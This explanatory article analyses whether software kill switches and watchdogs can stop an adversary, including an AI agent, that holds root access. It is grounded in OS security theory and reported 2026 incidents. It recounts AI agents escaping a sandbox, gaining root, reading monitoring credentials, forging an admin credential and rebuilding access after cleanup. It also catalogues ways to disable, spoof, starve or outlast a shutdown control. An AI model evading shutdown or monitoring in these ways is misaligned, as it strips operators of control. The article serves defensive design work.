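# Can software shutdown controls resist someone with full administrative access?

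## Shutdown controls, privilege levels and administrators

A shutdown control, often called a "kill switch" or "off-switch", is any mechanism for stopping a running system, such as an oil refinery, a web server or an AI agent. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out its own sequence of actions on a computer. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that shutdown controls are standard in industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when they detect dangerous conditions.

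Unlike a factory's red stop button, a computer's shutdown control is usually software, and it often runs on the machine it has to stop. Operating systems reserve their highest rights for an administrator (root or superuser on Linux, Administrator on Windows), and someone with administrator access can change almost any software on the machine, including the shutdown control. A control may therefore work in every drill but fail when an intruder, or the program it has to stop, holds those rights.

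The problem drew wide attention in 2026 because AI agents had gained administrator rights on real machines. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), during cybersecurity tests that July the company's agents got past the controls isolating them from the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. According to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), in September a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned over existential risk, its chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower progress, and its co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches, while a bill to require them was in a congressional committee. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers did not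 yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

### The layers of a computer

A computer runs its software in layers, and the order of the layers largely decides which program can stop which.

Ordinary programs, including AI agents and most of the tools that monitor them, run at the top, in user space. The processor prevents these programs from directly accessing hardware or one another's memory. To read a file or open a network connection, a program makes a system call, a request that hands control to the kernel at a fixed entry point.

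The kernel is the core of the operating system. It enforces permissions and can run processor instructions that user-space programs cannot. It also controls when each program runs and which memory that program may use, so it can stop or alter any program.

A rented cloud server usually has a hypervisor beneath the operating system. The hypervisor runs one or more complete operating systems as virtual machines, each with its own kernel. A kernel has full control inside its virtual machine but none over the hypervisor, which can pause or delete the whole virtual machine.

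Firmware operates below the operating system. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in the device's memory when the power is off. The firmware that starts a personal computer, the BIOS, runs before the operating system loads and can change what loads. Cooper, Polk and colleagues call this a "unique and privileged position" in *BIOS Protection Guidelines* and warn that a malicious change to the BIOS could leave a computer permanently unable to start or permanently infected with hostile code. Some firmware also keeps running after start-up, in a processor mode that the kernel cannot inspect.

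All of this depends on electrical power. To stop an AI system at a single site, "you literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall.

The order has a weakness because lower layers accept commands from higher ones. A kernel loads new code at an administrator's request. Firmware often accepts updates from a running operating system, and a hypervisor acts on commands from whoever holds its management account. Moving a shutdown control down a layer helps only if an opponent in the higher layer cannot send commands to the lower one.

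These layers describe one machine. An AI service runs on many, and several companies may own them, so Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), use a wider scheme of "intervention levels". These run from the hardware and physical infrastructure that an AI system needs up to the software and communications networks through which it acts, and are not meant to match the technical layers neatly. Every level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control over the switch and the ability to carry out an order. They may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. If a developer rents its computers, for instance, the data centre's operator controls the power switch.

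Each level also offers narrow and broad actions. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Blocking an address or withdrawing access may be enough to stop a malicious customer of a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, which would disrupt everyone else more. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident originates, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who is responsible for that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

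CSET's scheme is mostly about finding the right switch and the right person in time. Two switches at the same level can differ in whether they would still work against someone with administrator access, so the level alone can't be used to judge this.

### How a Linux machine stops a program

Linux stops programs with signals, numbered messages that the kernel delivers to a process (a running program). An ordinary stop begins with SIGTERM, the termination signal, which is only a request. According to the Linux manual's *signal(7)*, SIGTERM ends a program by default, but the program can ignore the signal, block it so that it waits undelivered, or catch it with a handler, a function in the program that runs instead. A database, for example, can use a handler to finish writing its records before it closes. But the handler is part of the program, so whoever wrote the program decided whether it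 would end on SIGTERM.

No program can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL or SIGSTOP, which suspends a process without ending it. When a signal has a handler, the kernel passes control to the program's code, but it carries out SIGKILL itself, removing the process without running any more of the program's instructions.

On most Linux servers, a supervisor program called systemd combines the two signals. By default, it sends SIGTERM to all the processes of a service, waits for a set time, and sends SIGKILL to any that remain, according to the Linux manual's *systemd.kill(5)*. Certain types of service can extend the wait by sending systemd repeated requests for more time, according to the manual's *systemd.service(5)*. This is sensible for a slow database but unsuitable for a program that somebody urgently wants to stop.

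SIGKILL is still a strong control against a program with ordinary privileges. It does not work as expected in a few well-known situations, none of which requires the program to be malicious.

Operators often configure systemd to restart services automatically when they exit unexpectedly, because most such exits are crashes. If someone kills the process directly, systemd treats this as a crash and restarts the program, by default after a tenth of a second. If they stop the service through systemd, systemd does not restart it. The same SIGKILL can therefore stop the service or only interrupt it briefly, depending on whether systemd sent it. Two other settings make systemd end only a service's main process, or no process at all, and count the service as stopped while the remaining processes keep running. The Linux manual advises against both settings.

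A process can also be waiting on hardware. When a disk copies data directly into memory, the kernel may suspend the program until the disk has finished, because such transfers are hard to interrupt safely. According to chrisdown.name's *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes* (2024), processes in this state typically do not respond even to SIGKILL. If the device never finishes, the process never ends. Systemd then marks the service as failed and leaves the operator to decide what to do. The operator may have to restart the machine and lose whatever it held in memory.

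Linux developers have narrowed this gap. Linux 2.6.25, released in 2008, added a new kind of waiting that a fatal signal can end. The article *TASK_KILLABLE* presents it as an alternative to the older, "potentially unkillable" kind, and kernel code now uses it widely. A stuck process is also less alarming than it sounds, because it cannot run any of its own instructions while it waits, and the kernel checks for pending signals before handing control back to it. The problems it causes are mostly practical, since it ties up memory and can delay the shutdown of everything around it.

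Copies are the larger problem for AI. A signal reaches processes on only one machine, but powerful AI systems run across many. As Axios put it, "There's no single plug to pull." Even a single agent is usually split between two groups of servers. One runs the model, and the other runs the actions it chooses, in isolated virtual computers in the cloud that OpenAI calls sandboxes. Killing the process in the sandbox ends that piece of work, but the model can start again somewhere else.

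### What administrator access includes

Root on Linux is a user with exceptional rights, not a separate layer. A program running as root still runs in user space and makes system calls, but it bypasses all the kernel's permission checks, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)*. Several of the resulting powers affect shutdown controls. Root can send any signal to other users' processes, including one that kills a monitor, and can read and change the memory of other programs. It can load new code into the kernel, restart the machine, rewrite the firewall rules and switch off the audit log. It can also set the clock, which affects any control that depends on a deadline.

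Since version 2.2, Linux has divided these powers into units called capabilities, and an operator can grant a program only some of them. This is meant to limit the damage if an attacker takes over a privileged program. A program that gives up a capability can regain it only by launching another program to which the system grants it. In practice the division is uneven, because so many operations depend on one capability that the manual suggests it could plausibly be called "the new root".

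Administrator access to one machine does not by itself give someone physical possession of it. It also does not give them rights over the hypervisor beneath a virtual machine, the cloud account that pays for it, or other computers and the keys they hold. Defenders can put a shutdown control in any of these places, beyond the administrator's reach.

Administrator access to one machine can lead to access it does not formally include, because an administrator can read nearly everything stored on the machine, including keys. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents used a recently disclosed flaw on July 19 to become root on a Linux machine beneath their testing environment. Root on that machine did not formally include access to the company's cloud, but the agents moved through connected systems until they had administrator access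 to part of it. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. In a separate run on the same day, another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

### Four ways a shutdown control can fail

To resist an opponent, a shutdown control must keep working while the opponent uses every right they hold. The control must fire when it should, the system must then stop and stay stopped until someone with authority restarts it, and no unauthorized person must be able to trigger the control. Each of these requirements can fail separately, and fixing one failure may not fix the others.

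A shutdown control may work properly but go unused. On June 27, three weeks before the agents gained root access, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents passing messages through a shared server. The staff on call decided that the test could continue, Axios reported. Another safeguard, software that reads the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, was not running on those tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of this software would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A person still has to do this, but OpenAI's stated goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

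Monitors also miss things while they are running. Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reported that half of the attacks escaped detection every time and that the monitoring caught only eight every time. If a stop command depends on such a monitor to trigger it, an attack the monitor misses won't trigger the command.

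Sometimes the control is triggered but the program keeps running, because it ignores SIGTERM, its process is waiting on a disk, or the operator killed only one of several copies. Anyone who checks can at least see this failure, which is presumably why CSET's questions include how to verify an intervention.

A stop can also work at first and later be undone, as when a system restarts automatically, without any ill intent. OpenAI's July clean-up is more worrying, although it targeted the agents' access, not the agents themselves. After the agents' activity caused the shared server to fail, the security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the agents' message board. The rebuild was complete by July 8. OpenAI says that on the same day, agents regained access to the internet and set up a new message board by another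 method. The company had resumed the tests, which gave the agents a reason and the time to rebuild.

The wrong party may trigger a shutdown control. On Linux, a process can send a signal to another if it is privileged or if both run under the same user account, according to the Linux manual's *kill(2)*. An agent can therefore kill its own monitor if the two share an account. To prevent one such accident, Linux lets the first process on the system, on which the others depend, receive only signals for which it has installed a handler. Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" with which an operator can halt anything from a single request to a customer's entire account, and a thief with that operator's password could presumably do the same.

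People can disagree about who counts as the wrong party. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, including access by allied institutions, and later reversed the order. From Washington's point of view this was a lawful use of a control, but for a European institution that relied on the models, it meant that someone else could cut off its access.

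### Four opponents

Whether a shutdown control can resist an opponent depends on what that opponent can change.

| Opponent | What it can do on the machine | What its rights do not bring |
|---|---|---|
| A program with ordinary rights | Ignore or delay a request to stop; signal processes under its own account; start further processes | Any defence against SIGKILL; any power over the kernel's rules |
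| A program that has gained administrator rights | Stop or alter other programs; load code into the kernel; restart the machine | Physical access; keys and accounts held elsewhere |
| A human intruder with administrator rights | The same | Keys and accounts held elsewhere; physical access, unless the intruder works or breaks in there |
| The owner | The same, and also replace the firmware, the disks or the whole computer | Keys that a manufacturer or other outsider keeps |

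An agent can move from the first row to the second without warning. OpenAI's agents started with ordinary rights inside a sandbox and became root by exploiting software flaws, some of them previously unknown. An operator who relies on SIGKILL to stop an agent is also relying on the agent not finding such a flaw first. The July 2026 intrusion shows that agents can acquire the rights they would need to interfere with a shutdown control. It is weak evidence about whether they would use those rights to avoid being stopped, because OpenAI attributes the intrusion to agents trying to pass a difficult test.

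The kernel treats an AI agent with root the same as a human intruder with root, but their abilities differ. Agents work quickly and in large numbers, and in July they divided tasks among themselves and shared what they found. A human can walk into a building or persuade a colleague to reveal a password. The difference in persuasion is already shrinking. One of OpenAI's agents proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and the objection came from another agent.

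Owners are an unusual case because the computer is theirs, so they need no flaw or stolen password to gain administrative access. The party that wants the computer stopped is an outsider, perhaps a government or the chip maker. An owner who controls the shutdown switch can also choose not to use it. Vermeer told Hall that operators have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is easy to build, because shutting a system down costs them money and makes them lose ground to competitors.

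## Why a program cannot bind someone who can rewrite it

An agent with root, a human intruder and the machine's owner have different abilities, but an ordinary software shutdown control fails against each of them for the same reason. The argument has three premises:

1. A shutdown control in user space consists of code, settings and running state, all on the machine.
2. An administrator of the machine can change the code, the settings and the running state.
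3. A control that its opponent can change works only with that opponent's consent.

So a user-space control can stop an administrator only if the administrator lets it.

The code is the program's instructions, stored in a file on disk and, while the program runs, also in memory. The settings include the limits that the program enforces and the entry that makes the operating system start it. The running state is what the program keeps in memory as it works, such as its latest reading and the time of its next check. Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, a list of problems that no software update can fix, describes even an operating system as "just a series of ones and zeroes" in files on the computer, so anyone who can change the files can change what the computer does. Some controls keep a part elsewhere, such as a key on another computer, and the argument does not apply to that part.

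Root can alter a program's running state and the code in use through its power over other programs' memory, and it can alter the settings and the code on disk because it is exempt from permission checks. On Windows, Microsoft's criteria for deciding which flaws to fix, revised in May 2026, include administrators in the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly and remain unaltered for a protection to hold. Administrators can disable security features and uninstall security updates, so Microsoft does not treat the line between an administrator and the main Windows kernel as a security boundary. By default, it issues no security update when someone finds a way across. The premise that an administrator can rewrite any program is weaker where an operator has configured the kernel to withhold some powers from administrators.

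"Consent" here includes cases where an administrator leaves a control working because they don't know or care about it. Many software controls probably survive only for this reason. But the premise concerns what a designer can count on, and a control that works only because nobody has bothered to change it could stop working at any time.

If a user-space control is protected by a second program that checks it for changes, or by a password required for new settings, an administrator can change those protections too, because they are code on the same machine. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains that finding out whether a user called O'Hara can get at a file means asking whether O'Hara has permission, then whether O'Hara can change the permissions, then whether O'Hara can change the rule about who may change them, and so on. When O'Hara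 is the administrator and the file belongs to a user-space control, the answer is yes at every step.

The argument does not apply to a program with ordinary rights, because the kernel blocks such a program from writing to the memory or files of a shutdown program that runs under a separate account. That protection ends once the opponent gains administrator access.

### Anderson's three requirements

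The US Air Force faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of specialists that no commercial system was safe for this, because a single hostile user could modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its controls. The designers had assumed that users would not be hostile, so they built the controls to contain accidents and errors.

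The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. Stopping a program was already one of these uses, listed as "stop" beside "read" and "write" in the study's sample table of permissions.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise nobody can rely on what it reports or enforces. It must always be invoked, so that programs cannot bypass it. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements.

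The study then applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitoring. But the operating system, which handled input and output for users' programs, mostly ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is counted as part of the mechanism, then the mechanism contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. On resistance to tampering, Anderson noted only that several teams had already broken into the system.

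A user-space shutdown program does somewhat better against an opponent with only ordinary rights, because the kernel protects it from tampering unless the opponent finds a flaw. But it usually fails the requirement that it be invoked constantly, because most such programs check the system every few seconds rather than intercepting each action. The program may be a few hundred lines that one person can read in an afternoon, but it depends on a kernel many times larger than GCOS III.

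A software shutdown control fails outright against an administrator, and Anderson's reasoning about why security checks must always run explains the failure. Anderson wrote that if a mechanism suspends its checks for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Linux suspends its permission checks for root. By Anderson's rule, an AI agent running as root is therefore part of the apparatus that is supposed to stop it, but it cannot meet the verification requirement because nobody can test a large AI model completely. Microsoft similarly counts administrators as part of the trusted computing base of Windows.

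According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer drew a first list of five design principles from Multics, an early multi-user system. The next year, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight, which they regarded as warnings rather than absolute rules. Three of the eight pose particular problems for a user-space shutdown program.

- **Fail-safe defaults.** A system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to allow it. A typical shutdown program works the other way round, since the agent runs unless the program objects. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a mistake in a mechanism of this kind tends to allow access and may go unnoticed in normal use. A shutdown program that has crashed looks, from the agent's side, just like one that has found nothing wrong.
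- **Complete mediation.** Someone or something must check every access for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A user-space program does not run during parts of these periods, and the machine may come back in a different condition from the one in which it went down.
- **Least privilege.** Every program should have only the rights that its job requires. An agent that never obtains root never becomes the opponent in the argument above, so this is the cheapest defence available. It is also the one that failed at OpenAI in July 2026.

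In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish protection from "mistake prevention". Many computers of the time had features that kept users from accidentally damaging one another's work, but they thought it would be wrong to claim that these features provided any security. Against an administrator, a user-space shutdown program provides only mistake prevention. It can still be well worth having, because many software problems are accidental.

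### A watchdog on one server

Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent on a Linux server and lets it spend $100 a day. A separate gateway program makes the payments and writes the day's total to a file. Every ten seconds, a watchdog program compares that total with the limit in its settings file. If the total is over the limit, the watchdog has systemd kill all the agent's processes and leave the service stopped.

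This works fairly well while the agent has ordinary rights. The agent cannot edit the limit or the total, and it cannot send signals to the watchdog, which runs under another account. It can still overspend between checks, by up to $20 if it spends $2 a second. More frequent checks would reduce the excess, but to eliminate it, the gateway would have to reject any payment that would break the limit, as a reference monitor would.

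*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) sets out exactly what such a monitor needs. The monitor runs alongside the program it controls, called the target, and receives as input each step the target is about to take. If the policy permits the step, the target takes it and the monitor updates its record. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the target. The model assumes that the monitor has enough control over the target to prevent any further steps, and that the target cannot corrupt the monitor. The second assumption holds if, for example, the target cannot write to the monitor's variables or rules. The monitor's input must also be correct and complete. If the company had let the agent keep its own spending total, an agent with ordinary rights could have defeated the watchdog by recording a smaller number.

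Suppose that the agent has spent $60 when it finds a flaw and gains root access. The watchdog keeps running, and the server looks the same to an operator who glances at it. But the agent can now edit the files that hold the limit and the total, and it can end the watchdog process, so neither of Schneider's assumptions still holds. The watchdog will kill the agent within ten seconds of its passing $100 only if the agent chooses not to interfere.

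### Five kinds of interference

An administrator can interfere with a shutdown control by stopping it, altering it, depriving it of input or processor time, feeding it false signals, or restarting what it stopped. Each of these causes one or more of the four failures: the control does not fire, it fires but the system keeps running, the system does not stay stopped, or the wrong party triggers the control.

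| Interference | What happens in the watchdog example | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the control | No watchdog is running when the total passes $100 | Does not fire |
| Altering it | The limit, the list of processes to kill, the restart setting or the list of people who may order a stop has changed | Any of the four, depending on the part |
| Starving it | The watchdog gets no new totals, or no processor time in which to read them | Does not fire, or fires late |
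| Feeding it false signals | The recorded total stays at $60 while spending climbs; the watchdog receives a false report that the agent has ended; or a false total makes it kill a harmless program | Does not fire; fires but the system keeps running; or the wrong party triggers it |
| Restarting what it stopped | The watchdog kills the agent, and the agent or a copy starts again | Does not stay stopped |

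Stopping the control is the crudest method and probably the easiest for a defender to notice, since a process is missing. False signals are harder to notice because the watchdog's code and settings are intact and its checks run on time. To detect them, a defender has to compare the watchdog's readings with an independent record, such as the bank's. Stolen credentials make the problem worse, since someone who holds a sensor's credentials, like those that OpenAI's agents could read in July 2026, may be able to send reports in its name.

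Starvation exploits the fact that programs seldom control when they run. According to the Linux manual, a process with the right privileges can change any other process's scheduling priority and choose which processors that process may use. Saltzer and Schroeder listed both disrupting a scheduling algorithm and firing a bullet into a computer as forms of sabotage.

Schneider's paper also shows why a watchdog cannot solve this problem by itself. A monitor that can only terminate its target cannot enforce a rule that no program may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, because terminating a program does not stop time from passing. A watchdog that has to run every ten seconds needs the same kind of limit on how long it waits for the processor. Only the kernel's scheduler can guarantee that limit, and an administrator can change the scheduler's instructions.

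An administrator can restart the agent without interfering with the watchdog. The watchdog may have worked as designed, and its records will correctly show that it killed the agent.

### Watchdogs that guard one another

A common response is to install several watchdogs, each of which restarts any other that stops, so an opponent gains very little by killing one.

*A Classic Tale* (Bennett, 1995), a piece of programmers' folklore passed on to an MIT mailing list, describes how well this can work. In the story, support staff at Motorola discovered in the mid-1970s that an ordinary program could gain supervisor rights on CP-V, a Xerox operating system. They reported the flaw, and when Xerox did nothing for months, they wrote two programs, Robin Hood and Friar Tuck, and ran them on Xerox's main development machine. The programs rewound tapes in the middle of jobs and printed insults to each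 other on the console. The operator called in the operating system's developers, who killed Robin Hood, but Friar Tuck detected the loss and started a new copy within milliseconds. The only ways to stop them were to kill both at once, which was very difficult, or to crash the system. Xerox's staff crashed it, but both programs came back when it restarted because they had altered the copy of the operating system that the machine loaded at start-up.

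The trick worked against the people in charge of the machine, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the two programs had supervisor rights and had used them to rewrite the operating system. A pair of user-space watchdogs has no such advantage over root. Xerox's developers were also typing commands by hand against programs that responded in milliseconds, whereas the kernel decides when every process runs. An administrator who can change the kernel can suspend all the watchdogs at once, so none can detect that the others have stopped. Xerox's staff eventually removed the programs by restarting the machine from a clean tape and reinstalling the operating system.

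Separation of privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, holds that a mechanism that needs two keys is sturdier than one that needs a single key. The benefit comes from giving the keys to different people or organisations, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough. Mutual watchdogs on one machine lack this benefit because the same administrator controls both. They do protect against crashes, and against an opponent who can kill processes only one at a time. They also give the operator more code to check and another reason why a program might restart after being killed. An agent with root could use the same arrangement to protect itself.

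### Hiding the control

Obfuscation is meant to make interference harder by making a program difficult to find or understand. But the machine must still be able to find and run whatever the designer has hidden. Microsoft makes this point about encryption keys that programs keep on the same computer as the data. However well a key is hidden, the software can find it, so a sufficiently motivated intruder can too. Such an intruder can find a watchdog's spending limit for the same reason.

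Saltzer and Schroeder called the effort needed to defeat a mechanism its "work factor" and gave the example of four-letter passwords, of which there are 26⁴, or 456,976. Someone who has to type each guess at a terminal might give up, while a computer that tries a million a second would finish in under half a second. For most mechanisms, including obfuscation, the work factor cannot be calculated, because the opponent wins by finding a mistake and nobody can say how long that will take.

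The password example also shows that the time needed to find a disguised watchdog depends heavily on the opponent. A disguise that would occupy a human intruder for a week may delay a group of AI agents far less, since agents read code quickly and, as in July 2026, can divide up the search. An administrator may not need to search at all, because someone who can suspend every unfamiliar program on the machine can stop the watchdog without identifying it.

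Hiding a control may still delay an agent, especially one that is not looking for it, and the delay is useful if somebody outside the machine is ready to act. But secrecy also has disadvantages for the defender. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that designs should be open so that many reviewers can examine them without weakening the protection, and that secrecy is unrealistic for anything distributed widely. A control that the operator's own staff cannot find or explain is unlikely to get a proper review, and they might remove it by mistake.

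### Recording the interference

Some defenders accept that the administrator may be able to defeat the watchdog, but expect that a reliable log will record it and somebody will respond.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered this approach under the name "compromise recording". They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers but must damage the cabinet, so the owner will know about the theft and can, for example, change a stolen battle plan. They doubted that the approach would work on computers, where an intrusion usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo internally stored records of tampering. An administrator is very well placed to do this. In the *Immutable Laws*, Microsoft advises keeping one system's audit records on another system with different administrators, or on media that nobody can rewrite.

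If the defender follows that advice and the record survives, it still does a different job from a shutdown control. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's model by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A log makes hidden interference observable, but the agent keeps running. Someone still has to read the entry and stop the agent by means it cannot change.

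Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the agent can do in the interval and whether anyone can reverse it. An hour of unwanted purchases may be mostly refundable. But if the agent has spent the hour copying itself or passing on secrets, a perfect record of how it disabled the watchdog will help investigators but do little to reverse the harm.

### Acting before the administrator does

The most serious objection is that a shutdown control can act before an administrator uses their rights to disable it. If the watchdog kills the purchasing agent while the agent still has ordinary rights, the agent cannot prevent it. Even an agent that has just become root needs time to find the watchdog and interfere with it, and a fast watchdog might kill the agent first.

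This is correct, and it is a good reason to make controls fast and trigger them early, but the watchdog must fire on the right event. The example watchdog checks spending, so it would not react to an agent that becomes root after spending $60, which is within the limit. A better watchdog would also look for unexpected changes in the agent's rights. But an agent that uses a previously unknown flaw may leave few signs that the designer thought to look for, and a longer gap between checks gives it more time to act.

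Winning the race does not ensure that the agent stays stopped. The kernel can remove the agent's processes in a moment, but the control must then keep them from running again until someone with authority restarts the system. An opponent needs to defeat the control only once during that period.

If the chance that something restarts a stopped agent in any given hour is p, and the hours are independent, the chance that the agent is still stopped after n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand, the agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying stopped for the first hour, but only about a 49 per cent chance of staying stopped for 30 days, or 720 hours. Real hours are not independent, and p may be close to zero if the stopped agent was the only opponent and left nothing behind that could restart it, but the operator seldom knows whether that is the case.

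A killed process cannot restart itself, but something else may restart it. A human intruder with root keeps that access when the watchdog kills a program, and can start the program again. An agent that held root for even a few seconds may have changed what the machine loads at start-up, as the programs Robin Hood and Friar Tuck did, or a copy of it may be running on another computer with a working key to this one. Ordinary automation, such as systemd's restart setting, can also restart the agent.

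Schneider's model avoids this problem by assuming that a fresh monitor starts with every target, so a restarted program is under control from its first step. On a real machine, an administrator can start the agent without starting the watchdog. To keep the agent stopped, the watchdog would have to keep running, keep its list of forbidden programs correct and recognise every copy of the agent under any name for as long as the stop order was in force. Throughout that time, anyone who still had root could change the watchdog's code, settings and running state.

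An operator who has killed an agent with administrator access must therefore withdraw the agent's rights and keys, and rebuild the system from a copy the agent could not have altered, before relying on the machine again. Xerox's staff rebuilt their system from a boot tape that Robin Hood and Friar Tuck could not change.

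## Operating-system protections that restrict administrators

The argument that a user-space control cannot bind an administrator rests on three premises. The second, that an administrator can change the control's code, settings and running state, is the easiest to attack. It was true of most computers in the 1980s, but the developers of all the major operating systems have since found ways to withhold some powers from administrators. On a carefully configured machine, an agent that becomes root may be unable to kill the watchdog, raise its spending limit or load code into the kernel.

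An operator could safely run a shutdown control on the same machine the control is meant to stop if these operating-system restrictions worked against every administrator. Whether they do depends on who can remove them.

### Mandatory access control on Linux

Under ordinary Linux permissions, the owner of a file decides who may use it, and root is exempt. Mandatory access control adds a second set of rules that applies to everyone, including root. In SELinux, a version first developed by the US National Security Agency, every process and file has a label, and a policy lists what processes with one label may do to processes and files with another. The kernel allows an action only if both the ordinary permissions and the policy permit it.

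Suppose the company with the purchasing agent writes such a policy. The agent's processes carry one label, the watchdog's processes and files carry another, and the policy does not allow processes with the first label to signal, debug or overwrite anything with the second. After spending $60, the agent finds a flaw and becomes root.

If the flaw was in a privileged program, the agent gains whatever access the policy gives that program, so the watchdog is safe as long as the policy also keeps that program away from it. If the flaw was in the kernel, the agent may be able to rewrite the kernel's memory, including the label on the agent's process and the setting that turns SELinux on. No policy can stop an agent that does this, because the kernel enforces the policy.

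SELinux's usual default policies confine network services, such as web servers, but leave an administrator's own sessions almost unrestricted because administrators must be able to repair the machine. SELinux may therefore barely restrict an intruder who logs in with a stolen administrator password. The policy also determines who may change it. One SELinux setting stops everyone from loading a new policy or switching off enforcement until the machine restarts. Few people use it, probably because it also restricts the operator.

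### Dropped capabilities and kernel lockdown

A Linux program that gives up one of root's capabilities can sometimes regain it by launching another program. An operator can prevent this by removing the capability from the program's bounding set, a limit that all the program's descendants inherit and cannot raise. Containers, which give a program its own restricted view of the system, rely on this limit. Root inside a typical container cannot load kernel code, set the clock or restart the machine. However, an administrator outside the container can start another one with more capabilities, and a flaw in the kernel, which all the containers share, can let a program escape its container.

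Kernel lockdown, part of Linux since version 5.4 in 2019, blocks the main ways root can change a running kernel. When lockdown is on, the kernel loads only new code signed with a key it trusts, and root cannot write directly to kernel memory. A stricter mode also prevents root from reading secrets in kernel memory. Root can turn on lockdown or switch to the stricter mode, but nobody can reverse either step without restarting the machine.

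Lockdown protects the kernel that enforces the SELinux policy, and the policy protects the watchdog. Root can still kill an ordinary process on a locked-down machine, so lockdown does not protect the watchdog directly. If the agent has root, neither lockdown nor the policy gives much protection without the other.

### BSD and macOS

FreeBSD, a relative of Linux that many network appliances use, has a simpler system called securelevels. The kernel keeps a number that root can raise but nobody can lower until the next restart. At level 1, root can no longer load kernel code or change files marked "immutable". Level 2 also prevents root from writing directly to disks or moving the clock by more than a second, which helps any control that depends on a deadline. At level 3, root can't change the firewall rules either. These protections are off by default.

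Securelevels can protect the watchdog's program file and its $100 limit, but not the day's spending total, which has to change, or the watchdog's process, which root can still kill. At start-up, the machine also reads many files before the securelevel rises, and the operator has to make every one of them immutable. If the operator misses one, an agent with root can alter it and wait for a restart.

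Apple added System Integrity Protection to the Mac in 2015. It keeps root from altering system files or attaching a debugger to Apple's processes, and it restricts the code that root can load into the kernel. Apple's updater can still change system files because Apple has signed it and given it a special permission. To turn the protection off, someone has to restart the Mac in recovery mode and change the setting there. Most of the protection covers Apple's software, so a company's own watchdog runs on a more trustworthy system but gets little direct protection.

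### Protected processes and tamper protection on Windows

Windows comes closest to protecting the watchdog's process itself. Since version 8.1, it has had a class of protected processes that the kernel stops other programs from terminating, even those with administrator rights. *Unveiling BYOVD Threats* (Monzani, Parata and colleagues, 2026) describes this class as a way to isolate sensitive components such as Microsoft's Defender antivirus and the service that handles logins.

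A program qualifies only if it carries a signature that Microsoft has approved for the purpose. Outsiders can join only one class, which Microsoft reserves for makers of anti-malware software, so the company with the purchasing agent could not simply put its own watchdog there.

The protection also has gaps. According to Symantec's *The BYOVD Epidemic*, an administrator who cannot kill a protected process can suspend it, and nothing restarts it because it still appears to be running. Windows ranks protected processes by trust, so an attacker who takes over a higher-ranking process can terminate those below it.

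Tamper protection blocks scripts and programs from turning off Defender features such as real-time scanning, even when they run as administrator. The owner of a home computer can still switch tamper protection off by hand. If an organisation manages the computer centrally, it controls the setting from a cloud console, and the local administrator cannot change it.

### Where the authority goes

| Restriction | What it withholds from an administrator | Who can lift it, apart from someone with a kernel flaw |
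|---|---|---|
| SELinux | Anything the policy forbids, including killing the watchdog | Anyone the policy allows to change it; anyone who controls the boot settings |
| Dropped capabilities | Chosen powers, such as loading kernel code | An administrator outside the restricted program |
| Kernel lockdown | Changes to the running kernel | Anyone who can restart with other boot settings |
| Securelevels | Kernel code, immutable files, the clock, the firewall | Anyone who can restart and has changed a start-up file |
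| System Integrity Protection | Changes to Apple's files and processes | An authorised user in recovery mode; Apple, with its signing key |
| Protected processes | Killing or altering security software | Microsoft, which controls who gets the signature |
| Tamper protection | Changes to antivirus settings | The organisation's cloud console, or the owner of a home computer |

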